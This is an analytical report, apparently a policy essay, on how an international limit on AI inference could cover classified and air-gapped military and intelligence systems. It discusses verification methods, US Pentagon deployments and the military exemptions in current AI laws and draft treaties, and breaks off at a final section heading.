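# Government, military and air-gapped AI inference under an international limit

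## What an inference limit would ask of a government

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and other classified programmes run AI models on networks that are disconnected from the internet and seldom discussed. An international limit on AI inference would be an agreement between states to restrict how much they run AI models, which models they run, or what they use them for. No such limit is in force, and most published proposals for international AI agreements focus on training, the earlier stage when a developer builds a model. Governments negotiating an inference limit would have to decide how to treat systems whose owners are unwilling to declare them or let them be inspected.

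### Training and inference

In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until the network performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of computer code. Both use specialised AI chips, and engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the leading openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

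Lawmakers began with training because a few large companies did it in a few very long computations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the main rules that set computation thresholds. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Britain's emerging code uses similar benchmarks. Ansari found no duties in any of them that apply to inference.

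Inference has since become a candidate for limits, partly because extra computation at run time makes a model more capable. An operator can have the model produce many answers and keep the best, let it reason at length before it replies, or connect it to tools and a memory so that it can work as an agent. By Ansari's figures, which are illustrative rather than measured, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons longer and samples more. In that case, a developer could stay under a training threshold and still reach the capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

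The other reason is that whoever holds a model can run as many copies as the available chips allow. With enough chips, a model that can do AI research or find weaknesses in other people's software can do the work of a research staff or a hacking unit. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone, which a ban on large training runs would not stop. On the other hand, he says that if dangerous results need a great deal of run-time computation, only large clusters can produce them, and those would already be monitored under a training agreement. How far an inference limit must reach therefore depends on how much inference it takes to do harm, and there is no settled figure for that.

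### What governments and researchers have proposed

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let states go on running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed progress towards superintelligence, and warned that controlling inference would need more invasive measures. Their judgement about capability weakens as companies work to automate AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concentrates on the main training run, but allows that later agreements might need to cover inference. It describes inference as difficult to monitor because the monitor has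 to know about all of it, including every copy of the model.

Proposals from the second half of 2026 come closer to covering inference, but do not limit a state's use of it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AIs above a given capability are developed, which again focuses on development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that at the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, addressing AI laboratories, called for limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards before each increase in capability.

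The proposal that deals most directly with inference is in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). AI companies would account for all their computing, an auditor would check the accounts, and the share used for research on new capabilities would be capped. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. Inference for customers would grow under the scheme, from 19% of a company's computing to 51% in their worked example. They wrote the scheme for companies, whose situation differs from that of a classified government network.

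### An air-gapped site as an example

An air gap isolates a network so that data enters or leaves only by a controlled, deliberate transfer, such as a technician carrying in a drive that security staff have scanned. New models and software updates come in this way, and any record of what the computers did has to be taken out the same way. A commercial cloud provider can meter a customer's use and report it over the internet within seconds, but outsiders can see an air-gapped network's meter readings only if its owner releases them.

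A hypothetical air-gapped site has 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, and intelligence analysts there use language models to translate intercepted messages and summarise reports. Its capacity is 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that lets negotiators add up different makes of chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this site's chips would cost a little over $300 million. The site would draw roughly 10 megawatts.

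The analysts only run models, but the same chips could train one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. They would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, the example site could pass that level in a little over a day if fast enough cables connect its chips. So rivals would want to know what the site does even under a treaty that did not restrict inference.

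### Four forms a limit could take

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the chip capacity each state may hold, either in the whole country or at any one site. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes the register this would need. Every party would list each cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Parties would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A verifier would have to count the chips, match the serial numbers and return to confirm that the total had not changed, but would not need to see any models or queries. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, proposed a related cap on processing speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can deliver.

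A chip ceiling is crude because it limits how much a state can run but not what it runs. It would also require an intelligence agency to disclose sensitive information. The example site is 625 times the size at which registration would begin, and its entry would show a rival where the analysts' computers are and roughly how much work they can handle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this as a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other secrets.

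A ceiling on computation per period would let a state keep its chips but limit how much it uses them. The example site has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a treaty might allow it to use half of them. The government would have to log and declare its usage. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the website of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what the log could record for each workload: the chip-hours it took, the type of chip, the user, the model, and a category such as internal inference, external inference or research. A single visit would not show a verifier how much the site computed last month, so this kind of limit needs meters that run continuously and that both sides trust. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain the total only weakly. A dated log would also show when the analysts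 were busiest, and a rival might guess from that which crisis they were following.

Barnett mentions two ways to monitor inference, one of which is to let chips run only models on a list that the parties have approved as safe. The amount of inference would then no longer matter. The government would declare each model, most likely by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The verifier would need evidence that the chips are running the weights behind the approved fingerprint and no other model. This would be difficult for an agency that adapts its models to secret data, because each round of adaptation produces a new fingerprint, and getting the new version approved could mean letting outsiders test a model that has absorbed classified material. Removing a model from the list would also be hard to enforce. Barnett regards the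 verifiable deletion of a model as an unsolved problem, so a banned model could remain in storage behind the air gap indefinitely.

The remaining form is a ban on certain uses, such as AI research, the development of biological weapons or attacks on other states' networks. Of the four forms, it comes closest to the harm that a treaty is meant to prevent. A government has little to declare beyond a promise and a description of what its systems are for, but the verifier has to learn what people ask the model and what it answers, or at least rely on an automatic filter that reads both. Some AI companies already run such filters on their customers' use, for instance to catch attempts at making biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete the filters are. A use ban is the worst of the four arrangements for the analysts' site, because their questions would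 reveal whom they are watching and what they have failed to find out, which is the material an intelligence service guards most closely.

### From declaration to response

Verification in arms control usually starts with a declaration, in which each state formally reports the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. The other parties then check that the declaration is accurate, search for anything it left out, and respond if they find a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) similarly divides the task for AI into confirming that declared computing was what its owner claimed and ruling out undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could take place at a hidden data centre or in spare hours at a known one.

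The first problem with the example site is getting it declared, because its owner may refuse to list it or may have negotiated a clause that exempts military and intelligence systems. Secrecy alone need not rule out a declaration, since a state can make one in confidence. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms in a classified annex. But a confidential declaration would still give the location to the government from which the agency most wants to hide it.

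Checking the declaration is harder still. Scher and colleagues list the methods that might be used at a data centre: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and rerunning a sample of the declared work. Most of these put a foreign official or a foreign device in the building, and all of them produce findings that must cross the air gap to be useful. Because militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, the draft allows more automated methods and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may see this arrangement as unfair. Automated methods also cannot yet make up for the reduced access. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

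States search with national technical means, which are their own intelligence tools, such as satellites, aircraft and signals interception, that work without the other side's help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. The example site is right at the 10-megawatt threshold, so its owner could get below it by dividing the chips between two buildings. Even when a satellite detects a military data centre, the image does not show whether the machines inside run a language model, break codes or forecast the weather. This is also a problem for honest states, because a government with no hidden AI chips on its bases still has to convince its rivals that it has none.

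The response to a suspected violation begins with a demand for answers and can end in sanctions or, in extreme cases, force. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council calls the inspection by consensus, the host must grant access within 24 hours. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. If checks at a declared site can't give enough assurance that a system is harmless, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, and the analysts would lose the system.

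A refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret, because a state may be hiding either a breach of the limit or only ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. At intelligence sites, either rule would turn routine secrecy into a treaty dispute unless the parties had already agreed on what an agency may withhold.

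## How AI models run on classified networks today

The 10,000-chip site is hypothetical, but real systems of this kind have existed since at least May 2024, when Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. It runs in a cloud with no internet connection, and only the US government could reach it. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft said that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model, and that it was the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet.

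Much more information is available about the United States than about any other country. It comes mainly from officials and suppliers, who readily name companies and give user numbers but say little about how many chips run the models or how heavily agencies use them.

### Impact Levels and the unclassified platform

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 6 as covering information up to secret and Level 7 as covering highly restricted data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 only a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems. Officials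 also refer to the networks by name. SIPR carries secret material and JWICS carries top secret material, while special access programmes restrict their information further. A system's Impact Level does not show which model it runs or how many chips it uses.

The department's best-known AI service is unclassified. GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025, offers commercial chatbots to service members, civilian staff and contractors at Level 5. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reported that the platform's version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information. The War Department counted 1.3 million users by May 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, put the total at 1.7 million by September, about 500,000 of them heavy users. The headline of an article published the same week, Graham (2026),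 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is hard to reconcile with that total.

These numbers don't measure classified use, and they are a poor guide to computation. The department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the platform's first five months, or a few dozen per user. A single unattended software agent can send a model more requests than that in a day.

The Maven Smart System is closer to classified use. The data-analysis company Palantir built it to combine intelligence and other data for commanders and to speed up targeting, and Anthropic's Claude ran inside it on classified networks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a rise that a Pentagon official linked to the war with Iran. The rise shows how fast demand can grow in wartime, although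 the count covers everyone who uses Maven and doesn't show how many of them query a language model, or at what classification. If negotiators had based a monthly computation limit on January's use, it might have started to restrict use just as commanders came to rely on the system.

### From one supplier to eight

Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. In February 2026 the administration designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract limits on military use. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The eight include both model developers and suppliers of chips or cloud computing.

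An agreement does not mean a working system is in place. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and the announcement gave no prices or availability dates. In late September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, still described extending frontier models to SIPR, JWICS and special access programmes as future work for the department.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that the move away from Anthropic's models was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or computation. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Maven had switched from Claude months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

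Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. However, the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they do not contradict Michael's later figure. The ban may also have exceptions. Breaking Defense mentioned reports in May that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

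The migration took more than six months, although the president had set a six-month deadline and the department wanted to remove the old models. If an inference limit allowed only approved models and the parties removed one from the list, a classified operator might need half a year to replace it, even if the operator was willing to comply.

### Taking a model across the air gap

For a closed model such as GPT-4, the developer or its cloud partner supplies the weights and the software that loads them onto the chips and handles requests. Staff carry the files across the air gap, then typically check a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that nothing changed on the way. An agency can instead download the weights of an openly released model without the developer knowing. Michael called open models a new effort for the department. Open models remove one possible source of evidence for a verifier,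 because the developer of a closed model has a record that a copy went to the government.

Before a system handles secrets, security officials have to accredit it, which means testing it and formally accepting the risk of running it. This can happen after the system is installed. Microsoft's model was already answering questions before the intelligence agencies had tested and approved it. Accreditation is designed to check whether secrets could leak or intruders could get in, so officials learn little from it about how much inference the system will run. But the paperwork normally includes an inventory of hardware and software, which a government could use to prepare a declaration.

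Once officials have approved the system, analysts can start to use it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a common design called retrieval-augmented generation. The agency keeps its documents in a separate, searchable library. If an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds the relevant reports that the analyst may read and passes them to the model with the question. The model answers from those reports, and its weights do not change. An analyst who works on Iraq can't use the model to learn about secret sources in China, because the software never gives the model those files.

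Microsoft kept its GPT-4 model static for a similar reason. A model that learned from analysts' questions might later repeat secret information to someone without the right clearance. Static models would also suit an inference limit based on approved fingerprints, but agencies may not keep using them. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data. Mazol said that the department cannot do such training in commercial data centres, and gave this as one reason for it to build its own.

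To update a model, staff repeat the transfer and, depending on what has changed, some of the accreditation. A developer can replace or withdraw a model on its public service overnight, but a copy on an isolated network keeps running until the operator removes it. Maven's users have received newer versions of ChatGPT, but public accounts do not show how often updates arrive or how far they trail the commercial versions. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models an agency is running from what a company currently sells.

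A running system can produce several kinds of log. The software that assigns work to chips records which chips were busy and for how long. The serving software can record the user, the model version and the amount of text going in and out, and the application can store the questions and answers. The chip records would be enough to check a ceiling on computation. Checking a ban on certain uses would depend on the questions and answers, but German reports that operators often set secure systems to erase these at the end of a session. Cleared employees of the company that hosts the system, or of the one that runs the application, may be able to read some of the logs, but the company that trained the model may receive none.

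### Who can see into each kind of site

How much anyone outside the agency can learn depends largely on who owns and operates the hardware. In a supplier's isolated cloud region, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon owns the chips and rents computing to government agencies. Claude reached the classified networks this way, through a 2024 deal in which Amazon provided the cloud and Palantir the software platform. The cloud company must know how many chips it has installed and how much power they draw, and it needs some measure of each customer's use for billing. Of the three arrangements, this one gives an outside company the most information, but the employees who know the details hold security clearances and cannot publish them.

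The host may not see what analysts ask. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue for air-gapped systems partly because ordinary cloud providers can see all of their clients' queries. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American deployments, notes that non-disclosure clauses may also prevent the companies that supply the models from explaining how the military uses them or whether it has adjusted the safety filters. It adds that even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details.

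A government's own data centre involves fewer outsiders. The Pentagon wants to build several under its AI Arsenal programme, and Mazol described them as government-owned and contractor-operated. The budget papers call for hardened buildings at multiple sites, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Each would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a secure space for handling the most restricted intelligence. The contractor would know how busy the chips were, the manufacturer would know how many it had delivered, and Congress would see the cost. If an agency ran the building with its own staff, no company would need to know anything after delivery.

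Some arrangements are mixed. NVIDIA describes AWS AI Factories as dedicated systems that Amazon operates inside a customer's data centre. A treaty that required building owners to report could therefore miss the company that holds the usage records.

Hardware in the field is the hardest to track. Mazol spoke of containerised computing for troops, and Novelly (2026), in *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*, reported in June that Amazon and Anduril, a weapons company, planned to bring mobile data centres to the front lines. The manufacturer knows how many units it has sold, but perhaps only the armed forces know where each one is and whether it is switched on. A unit's logs may stay on the machine until it next connects to a network or returns to base.

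A small field system can run a strong model. Sixteen H100 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte weights of a leading open model and leave some memory for running it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Two ordinary eight-chip servers in a shipping container could therefore run such a model without being registered.

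### How much capacity governments have

The United States has not published a count of the AI chips on its classified networks, so the best evidence is what companies and officials plan to build. The largest company figure is from Amazon, which in November 2025 announced an investment of up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers. That is as much power as 130 of the example sites would draw. The total covers Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which handles unclassified work, and there is no separate figure for the classified share. Construction was not due to start until 2026.

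In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans to install 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs, for classified government work at Level 6 and above. Amazon also promised to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs across its worldwide infrastructure in 2027 and 2028. It is unclear whether the 100,000 are part of the 2 million, but the classified order is about 5% of the total either way.

The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal in the 2027 fiscal year. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal", which probably includes the $29.5 billion. The proposal was still before Congress in September. Amazon's figures imply a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy a little under 0.8 gigawatts,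 or less if hardened buildings cost more.

A data centre on military land need not be a military system. In November 2026 the Army offered to lease land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to developers of commercial data centres, which could serve ordinary business customers (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army will consider only data centres that come with their own power plants. Some fully public government systems are as large as the classified ones. Solstice, a planned Energy Department supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that NVIDIA presents as a machine for scientific discovery, would have 100,000 GPUs, the same number as in Amazon's classified order.

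We can use these plans to estimate roughly what share of national capacity classified systems could take up. The table uses illustrative round numbers for power draw, with 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, and either 30 or 60 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States combined.

| Capacity counted as classified | Gigawatts | Share of 30 GW | Share of 60 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs | 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
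| Amazon's whole government expansion | 1.3 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| The same expansion plus AI Arsenal | 2.1 | 7.0% | 3.5% |

A share of a few per cent seems plausible on this basis, but the true figure could lie outside the range. The higher estimates include unclassified GovCloud capacity and money that Congress may never approve. But all three estimates leave out capacity already in service, any classified regions run by Microsoft, Google or Oracle, and any computers that intelligence agencies run themselves. They also measure capacity rather than inference.

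Officials' complaints suggest that secure computing is scarce. Mazol called compute one of the department's biggest challenges, and Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, wants models no larger than each task requires, to reduce the cost of inference. Even so, a small percentage can be a lot of computing. The lowest estimate, 100,000 GPUs, is ten times the number of chips at the example site, and current chips are faster than the H100.

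### What other states have disclosed

Germany, Britain and NATO have all bought an air-gapped version of Google's cloud, which can run without any connection to Google or the internet. The German armed forces' IT company announced its order in May 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence followed in September with a contract worth £400 million, and NATO's communications agency signed one in November. It is not clear from these contracts which AI models run on these systems or on how many chips. The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI developer, and has bought a classified AI supercomputer from Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

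The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. If the report is right, the model's weights contain secret material, and Israel would have more reason to refuse outside testing than an agency that runs a static commercial model.

For China, the main public evidence is procurement documents. Reuters reported in October 2025 that tenders from the People's Liberation Army named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek releases its weights openly, so a military unit can install them without leaving a sales record. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the unit received a working system or connected it to a classified network. China has published nothing comparable to Amazon's capacity figures, so a rival government would have to gauge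 China's classified inference from its own intelligence and from estimates of Chinese chip supply.

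## Where laws and treaties exempt military and intelligence systems

The main AI laws do not require governments to report their classified systems. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States exempted military and intelligence systems from their rules, and the UN General Assembly did much the same when it set up a scientific panel on AI. Depending on the rule, an exemption may turn on a system's purpose, the network it runs on, or the government's own judgement. The basis for the exemption affects how much an outsider could still learn about a site like the 10,000-chip example.

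### Exemptions in current AI rules

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts any AI system placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. A separate sentence preserves member states' powers over national security in general. If a member state's intelligence service owned the example site, it would not have to register the site with the EU, give the EU logs or disclose that the site existed.

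The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military systems. The following year, national governments extended the exemption to defence and national security, so it also covered civilian intelligence agencies. Civil-liberties groups objected that the EU treaties do not support such a broad exclusion, and some case law supported their objection. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot take a measure outside EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when the measure puts duties on private companies. It is unsettled how the Court would apply that reasoning to the exemption in Article 2(3) of the Act.

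The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Under Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, if police officers borrow an intelligence service's system for an ordinary criminal case, the Act applies to that use, and whoever is using the system must bring it into compliance. A product that a company sells to both armies and hospitals also falls under the Act, although the army's own use of it does not. But the Act has no procedure for checking whether a use on a classified network is exclusively military.

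The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence, which the organisation's founding statute also places outside its remit. A party also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention would therefore not cover the example site if an army ran it, and a government could choose not to apply the convention if its intelligence agency ran the site.

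A state's decision may still be reviewable even when a clause leaves that decision to the state. World trade rules let a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, and Russia argued in a dispute with Ukraine that no tribunal could question such a claim. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019 and examined whether an emergency in international relations existed. The panel could rely on public facts, but a tribunal reviewing a claim about a secret AI system would need evidence that only the claiming government holds.

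The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a mandate that covers only non-military AI. Leaving out military AI has little direct effect on verification, because the panel's 40 members summarise research and cannot regulate or inspect. Some of their work on commercial data centres could also apply to military systems, since armed forces use the same chips. But diplomats negotiating over military inference could not turn to the panel for agreed findings on the subject. The General Assembly handles military AI in a separate process.

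American rules usually depend on whether a system counts as a "national security system". The statutory definition covers federal information systems that are used for intelligence work, used to command military forces or built into a weapon, as well as any system that the government protects at all times as classified. Routine administrative systems such as payroll don't qualify merely because a military mission depends on them. But a payroll chatbot on a top secret network would qualify, because classification is enough by itself.

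The White House budget office's main memorandum on federal AI use, M-25-21 of April 2025, does not cover AI in national security systems. It also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the yearly inventory of AI uses that other agencies compile. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020 excluded defence and national security systems as defined by statute "or as determined by the agency", so an agency could decide whether the order applied to a system it ran.

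Exempt systems still have their own rules. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for national security uses of AI that banned some uses and required agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact ones. Other countries have no right to see those inventories. Congress also treats national security AI separately. The Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, deals only with the Defense Department's use of AI and went to the Armed Services Committee.

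### Whether the Sanders–Casar bill binds government agencies

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary contains no exemption for defence and intelligence agencies and does not mention them.

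This silence leaves unclear whether the ban would bind the agencies. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to a federal agency in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader and could include an agency, so much would depend on how the statute defined it. Congress addressed this problem in the Atomic Energy Act by defining "person" to include government agencies, except the commission that ran the nuclear weapons programme.

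Much of the bill seems designed for companies. Sanders and Casar want a "corporate death penalty" for entities that break the rules and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A court could not dissolve the National Security Agency, though prosecutors might be able to charge an official. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a requirement that firms get approval before public deployment, and installing a model on a classified network is arguably not public. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes approval before any deployment.

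The bill would probably affect the armed forces mainly through their suppliers, because companies built the models that the Pentagon is known to use. Its effect on a model that an agency trained for itself is the least certain. The bill might also cover existing systems. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on classified networks meet that test. Cappelletti reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

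### One model on two networks

Exemptions by purpose are harder to apply when a company sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry. Suppose a developer offers an EU chatbot based on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and also delivers the weights to a member state's defence ministry, which installs them on an air-gapped network. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and for the AI systems built from them. The duties on AI systems don't apply to the ministry's system, but the duties on the model still apply.

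The developer owes those duties because it has placed the model on the EU market. It must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP also counts as a potential systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. All of these duties still apply after the sale to the ministry. The Commission can also evaluate the model, and could use the commercial copy to do so without involving the ministry.

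The ministry's system consists of the model, its document library, user interface and access controls. Because the ministry uses it only for defence, the Act's duties on operators of high-risk systems, such as keeping logs, arranging human oversight and reporting serious incidents to the authorities, do not apply inside the ministry's network. The exemption still applies if the ministry alters the model, since Article 2(3) covers use "with or without modification".

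Incident reporting is less clear. The developer's own duty to report serious incidents has no written exception for military customers. But if the ministry's copy caused such an incident, the Commission would probably learn nothing about it. The developer might never hear of the incident, and any cleared staff who did could not pass on the details. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

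The ministry's model can also come to differ from the documented one. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, an organisation that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. An agency adapting a model to its own files would normally use far less, so the Commission's records would continue to describe the model as it was before delivery.

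The text also leaves unclear whether the exemption covers a model that a company sells only to defence ministries. Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", while neighbouring clauses on scientific research exempt "AI systems or AI models", so on a literal reading the company would still owe the duties on general-purpose models. A government could argue that the purchase falls under its national security powers, which the Act leaves untouched. That argument seems more likely to prevail, because the governments that negotiated the clause clearly wanted to keep defence out.

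The Commission's documentation would be a useful starting point for an inference limit based on approved models, because it describes what the ministry received. It would be of almost no use for a limit on chips or computation, because the Act's threshold counts the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it afterwards.

### A draft treaty that covers military sites

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no military exemption. Article V requires each state to put every cluster in its jurisdiction larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where other parties can monitor it. The draft limits training, but the treaty's technical body may approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Defence isn't on the list, and the United States and China could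 each veto any exception.

Article VII(5) of the draft accommodates sensitive sites by changing how inspectors check them, but it does not exempt them from checks. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention intelligence agencies and militaries mainly as owners of large computers unrelated to AI. The example site is a harder case because it runs AI models all day and its owner wants to hide what they are doing. The draft does not define a sensitive site, and it does not let the owner alone decide whether a site qualifies. The technical body would coordinate the different approaches.

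Several of the general rules would be hard for armed forces to follow. Inspectors might need to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which would rule out many servers near a front line or on a ship. A state would need the technical body's approval before it moved chips. The draft makes an exception for emergency moves made for safety or security reasons, which the state may report as soon as practicable. A government at war could rely on that exception for most of its chip moves. A state also could not destroy AI chips without oversight.

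The rules on training would intrude further. To run a training job above 10²² FLOP, a state would have to show the technical body its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the job in writing at the site. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s can perform that much computation in about 17 minutes. An agency adapting a model to intercepted messages could therefore have to show those messages to foreign officials. Scher and colleagues anticipate that some of the data could be classified and propose supervised access, with logs and safeguards against copying.

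The technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Both would see every party's chip register, including each other's and those of Britain and India. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same 16-chip rule, but its agency would share details of declared training runs only if it found a violation. Its 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, so neither superpower could block one alone.

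Scher and colleagues allow for the possibility that states will not declare everything. They expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through channels that leave records, and they suggest that inspectors check samples of sales data. They also concede that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers will provide some of the missing information. No government has adopted the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, so complete coverage would be much harder to negotiate than to write into a draft.

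### Three older exemptions and their results

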